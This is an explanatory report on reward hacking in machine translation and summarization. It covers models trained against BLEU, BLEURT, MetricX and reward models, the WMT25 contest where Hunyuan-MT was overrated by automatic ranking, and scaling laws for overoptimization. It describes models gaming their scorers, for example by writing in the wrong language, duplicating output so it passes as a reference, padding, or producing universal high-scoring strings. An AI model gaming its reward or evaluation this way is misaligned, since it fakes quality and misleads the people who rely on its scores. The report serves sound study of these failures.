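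They demonstrated the effect with a constant reward of 1 for every word. This reward carries no information, and on average its updates cancel out. But a model mostly samples its most likely words, so nearly every update makes those words more likely, and only the rare others make them less likely. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 words, they also gave one correct word twice the reward of its ten most likely competitors. After 100,000 steps, the correct word had become the model's first choice only if it had started in second place. In the real translation model, when the correct word wasn't the first choice, it was outside the top three about half the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind would then mostly improve models that were already nearly right.

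Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on two German–English models. One had already learned from the kind of text used for reinforcement learning, and the other came from a different domain. These are their BLEU scores:

| Reward | Familiar text | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
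| Constant | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, five samples compared per source | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar text, no reward improved scores much, which may explain why a constant reward had seemed to do as well as BLEU. In the new domain, informative rewards raised scores by up to 6.7 BLEU points and a constant reward added nothing, so the model was clearly learning from the reward. But BLEU was both the reward and the test, and nobody rated the translations. The experiment therefore shows that training can raise a metric substantially, but not how much better the translations became.

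### Learned metrics as rewards

Gehrmann says that metrics that compare meanings have markedly reduced reward hacking, because they no longer reward relevant words without fluent context. The first tests of BLEURT as a reward gave this view some support. Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, found that training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores by a large margin, and human raters found that the translations conveyed the source more accurately and completely.

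BLEURT nevertheless has a serious flaw. Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on several metrics. With BLEURT as the reward, the models learned to produce strings that get high BLEURT scores whatever the source says. The two findings are compatible, because training on a scorer can improve translations for a while even if the scorer has a flaw that longer or stronger training will expose.

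*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways such flaws get into a learned reward. Some human ratings may be systematically wrong. A harmless feature may happen to accompany good ratings. Or the rated examples may not include some kinds of text, which makes the scorer's behavior on them unpredictable.

To measure the consequences exactly, they used Sudoku as a text-generation task. The model receives the first part of a grid and writes the remaining numbers, and a program can check whether the result is valid. The reward came from a classifier trained to recognize valid grids, whose training examples had a different planted flaw in each experiment:

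| Flaw in the classifier's examples | Classifier's test accuracy | Valid grids during training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids in a million, all ending in 7, labeled valid | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number among the last nine | 99.9% | about 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the first experiment, a model trained only on the examples labeled valid completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward above 0.8, but about 85% of the grids ended in 7 and most were invalid. The mislabeled examples made up 0.05% of the data, and the test set came from the same source, so the classifier's test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

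Something similar happened in translation when Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese–English model on a word-level reward learned from errors that MQM annotators had marked. Annotators had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked, and during training the share of translations that contained one rose above three-quarters. In another run, the model overused the word "conduct". It translated a sentence about evidence that the Zika virus was spreading to say that countries could "conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". These runs included a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. BLEU was 23.1 before training and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards.

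With a small version of BLEURT as the reward, the failure was easier to miss. BLEURT rose from 63.9 to 65.5 on a German–English test set, a gain that many papers would report as a success. But translations of very long passages became increasingly repetitive during training. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences, so the data offered few examples for learning to penalize such text. On long passages, the most repetitive translations scored 42.7 on average and the least repetitive scored 42.3. Very long passages are rare, so most of the gain may still have been real. The researchers did not ask human raters, and they chose their examples to show that these failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

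Preference training can produce the same disagreement between metrics. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2024) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on high-quality translations. Preference training did consistently better on the metric used to label the preference pairs, but its results on other metrics were unstable, with frequent disagreement between learned metrics and word-overlap metrics in particular.

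### A reward model that training outran

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure with a modern language model in *RIVAL*. Their team at the Chinese video company Bilibili wanted to translate colloquial subtitles into English. They built a reward model from pairs of translations, one by GPT-4o and one by Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model they planned to train. The trained reward model preferred GPT-4o's version 99.5% of the time.

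Qwen's reward kept rising during training, but separate scores from GPT-4o showed the gap to the better translations narrowing and then widening again. Qwen had learned, among other things, to add translations of lines that weren't in the source. The reward model was trained only on the original Qwen's mistakes, and the trained Qwen made different ones. The team had also set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept Qwen's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

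Their remedy was to alternate. After each round of training, the reward model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's latest ones, and then Qwen trained against the updated version. Li and colleagues evaluated the results with CometKiwi and with GPT-4o, which scored accuracy, completeness, coherence and style from 1 to 4:

| | GPT-4o, average | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
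| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

In the third round, the score from GPT-4o fell and the score from CometKiwi rose, so the two metrics rank different versions best. Neither was used as the reward, but GPT-4o isn't independent of it, because GPT-4o produced the translations that the reward model was trained to favor and was given them as references when scoring. Li and colleagues also had three people rate subtitle translations and report that their ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's. Such agreement on average scores supports the overall improvement, but it doesn't settle which of the last two rounds was better, because the difference between them is so small.

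On news and other formal text from WMT, the team could also measure BLEU. Over three rounds of English-to-Chinese training with the preference reward alone, CometKiwi rose from 69.64 to 70.83 to 71.91, while BLEU fell from 33.34 to 31.74 to 30.14. When the researchers also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, both metrics rose and BLEU reached 39.39, but its rise was no longer independent evidence because BLEU was now part of the reward.

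Training the same model only between English and Chinese also made it worse at translating from English into German, which the main test could not detect. BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 and CometKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both scores more.

### Repairing MetricX

The most informative recent experiment, reported in *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), starts with a collapse and ends with a human evaluation. The researchers wanted to improve translation into languages that have few human translations to learn from. They had no reference translations, so they used the largest version of MetricX-24 as a reference-free reward. They trained LLaMAX, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 254,000 source sentences covering 1,016 source-target language pairs.

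With MetricX as the only reward, 92% of the trained model's translations were in the wrong language. MetricX isn't given the language the user asked for, so a fluent translation into another language can score very well. In one example, the model should have translated a sentence into Chinese but paraphrased it in English, and MetricX gave this an error score of only 0.66 out of 25.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to exploit an odder weakness in MetricX by writing its translation twice, and it eventually did this in every case. MetricX can work with or without a reference and receives all its inputs joined into one string, so the second copy apparently passed for a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

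Liu and colleagues then repaired the reward in two steps. A language-identification program gave any translation in the wrong language the worst possible score. A second program matched the words of the translation with those of the source, which penalized both omissions and additions. The full reward, with MetricX's error score counted as negative, is

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x, y) + 20\,F_1(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

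where *F*₁ is high if most words on each side have a match on the other. The next table shows what each step did. spBLEU is a version of BLEU suited to many languages, and the XCOMET figures count any translation in the wrong language as zero. Both scores are averages for translation out of seven languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
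| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The third row matters most for anyone who relies on a held-out learned scorer. With the language check in place, the model still padded its translations, which averaged 79 tokens (words or parts of words) against 62 for the human references. Its XCOMET score still rose by five points, slightly above that of the fully repaired version, while its spBLEU score fell by more than three points. A developer who trained on MetricX and checked with XCOMET would have kept the padded version.

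XCOMET scores might not even have revealed the wrong-language problem without the rule that set such translations to zero. XCOMET gave 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation of a sentence that should have been translated into Chinese.

The researchers chose the weight of 20 for word matching because it gave the best spBLEU on development data. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 took spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but made both learned scores slightly worse, and selecting by MetricX would have meant a weight of 0. Because spBLEU was used to choose the weight, it is a little less independent as a test, though training never optimized it directly.

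Liu and colleagues also used the repaired reward for selection. They drew 32 translations per source, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on the results. The comparison with reinforcement learning, averaged over 1,414 language directions for spBLEU and over the supported ones for the learned scorers, shows what repeated training adds:

| | MetricX (error) | XCOMET | spBLEU |
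|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX before training | 7.42 | 64.97 | 17.27 |
| Fine-tuned on selected translations | 6.70 | 67.27 | 18.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.40 | 71.34 | 19.49 |

Reinforcement learning improved MetricX and XCOMET scores about 2.8 times as much as fine-tuning did, but spBLEU scores only 1.4 times as much. Part of the extra gain could be error that the two learned scorers share, or spBLEU could be less sensitive to real improvements, since it only rewards matching the reference's wording. The MetricX scores are the weakest evidence in the table because the same model supplied the reward, although a reference was added for the evaluation.

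Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the training, scored the original LLaMAX's translations at 57.25 out of 100 and the trained version's at 67.03. Native speakers then compared the two models' translations without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 42% of comparisons from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and the original in 24%. The figures from English to Kannada were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties.

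Unlike the 2018 summarization studies, this evaluation compares a model with its own earlier version, so the improvement human raters found can be attributed to the training. It covers only two language directions, and its results support the repaired reward, not MetricX alone. The repairs addressed failures the researchers had already noticed by reading outputs. If MetricX has other flaws that word matching and language identification don't detect, the same training could still amplify them.

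## The 2025 machine translation contest: automatic ranking against human ranking

The 2025 WMT contest ranked the same translation systems twice, once with automatic scorers and once with human annotators. Some entrants had trained their systems on scorers closely related to those used in the automatic ranking and others had not, so the contest is a natural experiment on metric interference. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems, of which participants submitted 36 and the organizers collected 24 from language models and online translation services. The organizers commissioned new reference translations for the contest, so memorized references can hardly explain a high score.

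### How AutoRank worked

Sixty systems were too many for human annotators, so the organizers used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to decide which ones people would rate. For most language pairs it combined five scorers:

- GPT-4.1 with GEMBA-ESA, a GEMBA prompt modeled on the ESA protocol
- Command A, a language model from Cohere, with the same prompt
- MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, which also reads the reference
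- XCOMET-XL, which also reads the reference
- CometKiwi-XL, which does not

For English to Italian, which had no reference translation, the organizers left out CometKiwi because MetricX and XCOMET can also run without a reference. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++ because nobody had established that the learned scorers work for those languages.

For each scorer *m*, AutoRank averages a system's scores over the test set to get *x*ₛ, then rescales the result:

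$$z_s^{(m)} = \frac{x_s^{(m)} - \text{median}^{(m)}}{\max\left(\varepsilon,\; Q_{100}^{(m)} - Q_{25}^{(m)}\right)}$$

*Q*₁₀₀ is the highest system score, *Q*₂₅ is the 25th percentile, and ε prevents division by zero. If five systems score 70, 80, 84, 86 and 90, the median is 84 and the denominator is 90 − 80 = 10, so the rescaled scores are −1.4, −0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. A much lower score for the last-placed system would leave the other four rescaled scores unchanged. AutoRank then averages the rescaled scores over the scorers with equal weights and stretches the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst of *N* systems gets *N*. With only one scorer, the five systems would get 5, 3, 2.2, 1.8 and 1. The third-best system gets 2.2 rather than 3 because the values reflect the distances between systems as well as their order.

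For each language pair, the organizers first used AutoRank to pick the eight best "constrained" systems, which have open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. They then added the best of the rest until they had about 18. Annotators might never have seen output from a system that AutoRank badly underrated, so the contest is better at exposing overrated systems than underrated ones.

The organizers combined scorers that use reference translations with scorers that don't, so that their weaknesses would partly offset each other. They also hoped that GEMBA would reduce the advantage of systems that choose their outputs with a metric, but some participants had used GEMBA as a reward.

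### How Tencent trained Hunyuan-MT

Tencent was one of those participants. Its entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, was built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes how Tencent trained this model family. The team filtered the translated text for pretraining with CometKiwi. It then fine-tuned the model on about 3 million translation pairs, after discarding those that scored too low with CometKiwi or with the language model DeepSeek-V3 under a GEMBA prompt. A second round of fine-tuning used about 268,000 pairs chosen by a stricter selection.

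The last stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization. Its main rewards were XCOMET-XXL scores and scores from DeepSeek-V3, which was given a prompt adapted from GEMBA. The team added a reward for matching the reference's terminology, since XCOMET scores might not reflect it well. They also added a penalty for repetition, because outputs tended to become repetitive late in training.

The training scorers correspond to AutoRank's as follows:

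| AutoRank scorer | Closest scorer in Hunyuan-MT's training | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | XCOMET-XXL, a larger version | Reward |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek-V3 | Reward and data filter |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek-V3 | Reward and data filter |
| CometKiwi-XL | CometKiwi, the 2022 version | Data filter |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | None | None |

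None of the five is the exact model that Tencent used, but four are closely related to models used in the training. The fifth, MetricX, was trained on WMT ratings, as XCOMET was.

### First by AutoRank, lower with annotators

The organizers released the automatic results in August 2025. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that these results might favor systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, and that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. Hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that annotators later rated. The abstract of the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* claims first place in 30 of 31 pairs, including 15 with no human evaluation, and doesn't mention that the ranking was automatic.

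Annotators then rated the selected systems. Kocmi and colleagues give each system a range of ranks, which extends up and down from its position until it reaches a system with a significantly different score. Where human translations exist, they count as an entry.

The next table covers the 14 pairs in which AutoRank used learned scorers. Hunyuan-MT's AutoRank value was 1.0 in all of them. The last two columns give the general-purpose language model whose human score was closest to Hunyuan-MT's, and that model's AutoRank value. The human scores for Korean and Japanese–Chinese are MQM scores instead of ESA scores, so for those two pairs a score nearer zero is better.

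| Language pair | Human rank | Human score | Closest general model | Its AutoRank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (−2.7) | 2.5 |
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | GPT-4.1 (79.0) | 4.5 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.4) | 4.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (88.7) | 3.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | GPT-4.1 (92.1) | 1.3 |
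| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | Claude 4 (86.9) | 7.2 |
| English–Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | GPT-4.1 (92.5) | 3.4 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 3–7 | −6.1 | GPT-4.1 (−6.2) | 4.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | GPT-4.1 (87.9) | 3.5 |
| Czech–German | 4–7 | 87.2 | Mistral Medium (87.0) | 4.2 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | GPT-4.1 (68.0) | 1.9 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | GPT-4.1 (72.2) | 3.0 |
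| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | DeepSeek-V3 (79.3) | 4.7 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | Command R7B (3.7) | 11.6 |

In 12 of the 14 pairs, at least one other machine system was significantly better than Hunyuan-MT. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, and Kocmi and colleagues put it in the top group in 14 of all 16 pairs.

The last column shows roughly how much AutoRank overrated Hunyuan-MT. Excluding Egyptian Arabic, the median value for general models that humans rated about as highly is 3.5, which is 2.5 units behind Hunyuan-MT. That gap is small on a scale that runs to about 40, but very weak systems take up much of the scale. In English-to-Italian translation, a gap of about this size separates GPT-4.1 from Mistral Medium, which annotators scored five points lower.

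Much of Hunyuan-MT's quality was nevertheless real. It was the best constrained system in ten language pairs, and its human score was higher than DeepSeek-V3's in 11 of the 14 pairs where annotators rated both, although DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and generated some of Hunyuan-MT's training data. For Serbian, a translation researcher separately annotated 40 documents in nine versions and gave Hunyuan-MT 85.8 points, compared with 87.4 for Gemini, 86.9 for the human translation and 82.8 for GPT-4.1. But no one entered the version of Hunyuan-MT from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the contest how much of this quality came from the rewards and how much from the fine-tuning data.

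### Whether the shared scorers caused the gap

Kocmi and colleagues say that Hunyuan-MT's rewards "may" explain why it fell in the human ranking. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more firmly that metrics used in training gave some models "artificially higher scores", but they report no experiment that isolates the effect.

Some of the fall would have happened anyway. A system ranked first can only stay there or drop in another ranking, and the leader of any noisy ranking has probably had some luck. Luck alone would not put the same system first in 15 language pairs, but a style that the scorers happen to rate highly could, even if nobody had trained on them. The two rankings also covered different texts, since AutoRank used the whole test set and annotators rated the half on which the systems' translations differed most.

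AutoRank ranked two language pairs by chrF++ alone. These offer a partial check, because chrF++ was not one of Hunyuan-MT's rewards. In one of them, English to Maasai, Hunyuan-MT still came first by AutoRank and sixth with annotators. A shared scorer can't explain that first place, which weakens the case that shared scorers explain every other one. However, the human ranking for Maasai is weak evidence, because even the professional translation scored only 9.6 out of 100, many systems wrote Swahili instead, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another.

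Hunyuan-MT came first by AutoRank in every pair except Bhojpuri, where its AutoRank was 11.5. Annotators gave it 1.7 points for Bhojpuri, the lowest score of the 19 entries they rated. Such a low score suggests that it mostly wrote in another language, since annotators were instructed to give 0 for that. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first by both chrF++ and the annotators' scores.

The result for Egyptian Arabic probably has a different cause. Hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 there and GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, although AutoRank had put GPT-4.1 well behind Hunyuan-MT, at 6.7. According to Kocmi and colleagues, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that scorers are likely to miss if the target language isn't specified in their input. Gemini's scores support this explanation. They were above 80 for stories, social media posts and speech but 0.9 for news, a gap that is hard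 to explain by ordinary translation errors.

The four systems that AutoRank rated highest for Egyptian Arabic all received less than 4 points from annotators. A scorer that can't distinguish Egyptian from standard Arabic will overrate standard Arabic from any system, whether or not the system's developers trained it with that scorer. The result for this language pair is therefore better evidence of what the scorers fail to detect than of what Hunyuan-MT learned from its rewards.

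### How far to trust the annotators

The annotators' reliability also varied widely. Kocmi and colleagues had all the annotators for a language pair rate the same control texts, then correlated their scores. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, perhaps because the wrong variety of Arabic is easy to recognize. It was 0.69 for Icelandic and 0.53 for Estonian, but only 0.36 for Russian, 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai.

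Hunyuan-MT's low rank in Japanese therefore deserves some caution. It trailed Gemini most on literary text, scoring 75.6 to Gemini's 87.3, while the two were less than two points apart on speech. All the English literary text came from two chapters of one amateur story, so this one story had a large effect on the ranking. Icelandic and Estonian are better evidence of overrating because the annotators agreed more. Gemini beat Hunyuan-MT by 14 points in Icelandic and nearly nine in Estonian, despite having a worse AutoRank value in both.

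### One model with and without tuning

The contest also allows a closer comparison, between two versions of Command A. The organizers collected translations from the ordinary model, and Cohere entered a version tuned for translation. Cohere had trained this version on preference pairs and had it reason step by step. It then applied MBR decoding to as many as 20 candidates, mainly with a version of MetricX as the scorer. In the seven pairs where AutoRank used learned scorers and annotators rated both versions, the results were:

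| Language pair | AutoRank value, ordinary → tuned | Human score, ordinary → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

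The tuned version had a much better AutoRank score in all seven pairs, but human scores clearly improved in only three. In Italian and Korean, the two versions' human rank ranges overlap, so the human ranking doesn't clearly confirm a gain, even though Italian had the largest AutoRank gain. In the other two pairs, annotators ranked the tuned version lower.

Both versions start from the same model, so this comparison avoids the main difficulty of comparing Hunyuan-MT with Gemini. It still doesn't isolate the effect of MetricX, because Cohere changed several things at once and Command A was also one of AutoRank's judges. The German loss is the more informative of the two because it doesn't involve the wrong variety of a language, although Kocmi and colleagues don't report annotator agreement for German.

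### What AutoRank's scorers knew about single paragraphs

One reason the scorers were easy to satisfy without better translation is that some of them could barely rank the contest's translations paragraph by paragraph. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight contest translations of each source text and compared the scorers' order with the annotators'. They used Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so that chance gives about zero:

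| | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 22.4% | 30.6% |

The annotators agreed poorly in both languages, and this noise lowers every figure in the table. But Gemini did several times better on the same ratings, so noise alone doesn't explain why the two metrics failed. CometKiwi-XL picked the best of the eight translations about 16% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. In the normal model, nearly all of the score gain from selecting or training with a scorer this weak would be error.

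As in the 2025 evaluation task, tuned systems may have lowered the metrics' results, and the test doesn't include XCOMET, Hunyuan-MT's main learned reward.

### The contests before and after

Something similar had happened in 2024 with the Tower system that Pombal and colleagues examined, which used COMET for MBR decoding. For 2025 the organizers gave AutoRank a broader set of scorers. This didn't solve the problem, partly because entrants had broadened their rewards too. Hunyuan-MT's reward combined a learned metric with a language-model judge, much as AutoRank did.

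For its 2026 contest, WMT stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems people rate (WMT, 2026). The organizers promised human evaluation for every entry except obviously broken ones, but reserved the right to drop the weakest unconstrained systems if too many teams entered. To make this affordable, they planned to allocate annotators' time dynamically. They also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking, the kind of result Tencent had announced in 2025.

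The same rules recommend Hunyuan-MT as a starting point for new entries. A team that follows this advice begins with weights already trained using XCOMET and GEMBA, even if it uses no metric in its own training. XCOMET would therefore be a poor held-out scorer for that team's system.

WMT scheduled the 2026 conference for October 28–29 in Budapest. *Hy-MT3* cites the findings paper under the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", so the organizers evidently went ahead with the new method.

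One entry in the 2026 evaluation task shows why an automatic ranking would have been hard to interpret. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks that year's translations with a language-model judge that sees no reference translation. Machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, the best in the ranking, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may be more polished, or the judge may prefer text that stays close to the structure of the source. According to the paper, only human judgments can distinguish between the two explanations.

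Entrants have also begun to select translations with the newer judges. For their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues generated candidates with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare them in pairs, and kept the winner. Gemini agreed with annotators much better than CometKiwi did, so the selection probably improved the translations more. But a ranking by Gemini would favor this entry for the same reason that AutoRank favored Hunyuan-MT.

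## How agreement with quality changes as optimization continues

Before using a scorer, developers usually check how well it agrees with human raters on a sample of outputs. Training then changes the model's outputs. By the end, the model may rarely write anything like the texts in that sample, so the measured agreement may no longer hold, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

### Drift in the outputs and changes in the scorer

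*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with human evaluation as the cases it scores change. The paper mainly discusses changes in users and policies, but optimization can also cause judge drift because it changes what the model writes.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured an early case of falling agreement. When labelers compared two summaries from models trained only on human-written summaries, ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance. That model was not trained to maximize ROUGE, so a scorer can lose agreement without being the target of the optimization. Part of the fall may be because the better model's summaries differ less in quality. The team's reward models still agreed with labelers 62%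 of the time, perhaps because the team kept adding labels for summaries from its newer models.

A separate problem is that the scorer itself can change. Many developers use a language-model judge through another company's interface, and that company can replace the model without notice. In one test in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), changing the judge from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such changes with a smaller judge and with a stricter prompt, to test methods for telling whether the system or the judge has changed.

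A simple check is to rescore a fixed set of old outputs from time to time. If their scores change, the scorer has changed. If their scores stay the same while human raters increasingly disagree with the scorer about new outputs, the scorer is drifting. The same check works for human raters, whose standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of chat models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 such models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend on other unchanged pairs reduced that average to 0.19 points.

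### Human ratings at rising optimization strength

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how quality changed with the amount of optimization. They trained several summarizers against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones.

Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers' preferences fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as predicted preference rose. Selecting the best of *N* summaries by ROUGE produced a similar rise and fall, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a learned reward model.

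Before the peak, the gains were large. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. The reward model already showed one flaw that optimization could exploit. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

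### KL divergence and the shape of the curve

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at hundreds of points during optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and measured quality with the large one.

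They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model π and the starting model π₀:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum covers all possible outputs *y*, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each. Raising one probability to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.020. Doubling the change, to 0.7, gives 0.082, about four times as much. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, Gao and colleagues used its square root, *d*, as their measure of distance.

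Best-of-*n* selection has a known KL divergence. Let *u* be the share of the model's outputs that the scorer ranks below a given output. For a random output, *u* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log *u* is −1/*n*. Averaging log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) therefore gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This assumes that no two outputs tie. In general the formula is an upper bound.

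The quality gain *R*, as the large reward model measured it, fitted a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the scorer becomes misleading. In the static normal model, quality always rises with the score, so β would be close to zero.

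Quality peaks where its slope with respect to the distance *d* is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) with a gain of β*d*, and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

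With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* selection gives:

| Candidates | KL divergence | *d* | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Choosing among 60,000 candidates is barely better than choosing among four. A model past its peak quality is over-optimized, but it may still be better than the model it started from.

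For reinforcement learning, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when *d* = 4.48, a KL divergence of 20. It falls to 0.70 at a KL divergence of 60. Larger distances are typical of reinforcement learning because it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A KL penalty didn't raise the quality reached at a given KL distance from the starting model, so its effect was similar to stopping early.

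### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears in preference training, which may not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape found for best-of-*n*, fits about equally well. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

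The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ and prove an upper limit on the gain:

$$R \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to fit the scorer, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The gain is limited because *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* responses, and the best of 2*M* normal draws is only about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above average. If *p* is 0.1 and *K* is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit from 3.3σ to 4.9σ, an increase of about half.

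They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in and Qwen3 scorers of up to 4 billion parameters, each fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log *M*, although log *M* itself fitted the smallest scorer's results almost as well. Over-optimization starts later with more data, but the delay grows slowly. They located each peak using the stand-in's scores, which a developer with only the training scorer wouldn't have. They left tests with real human preferences and actual training for future work.

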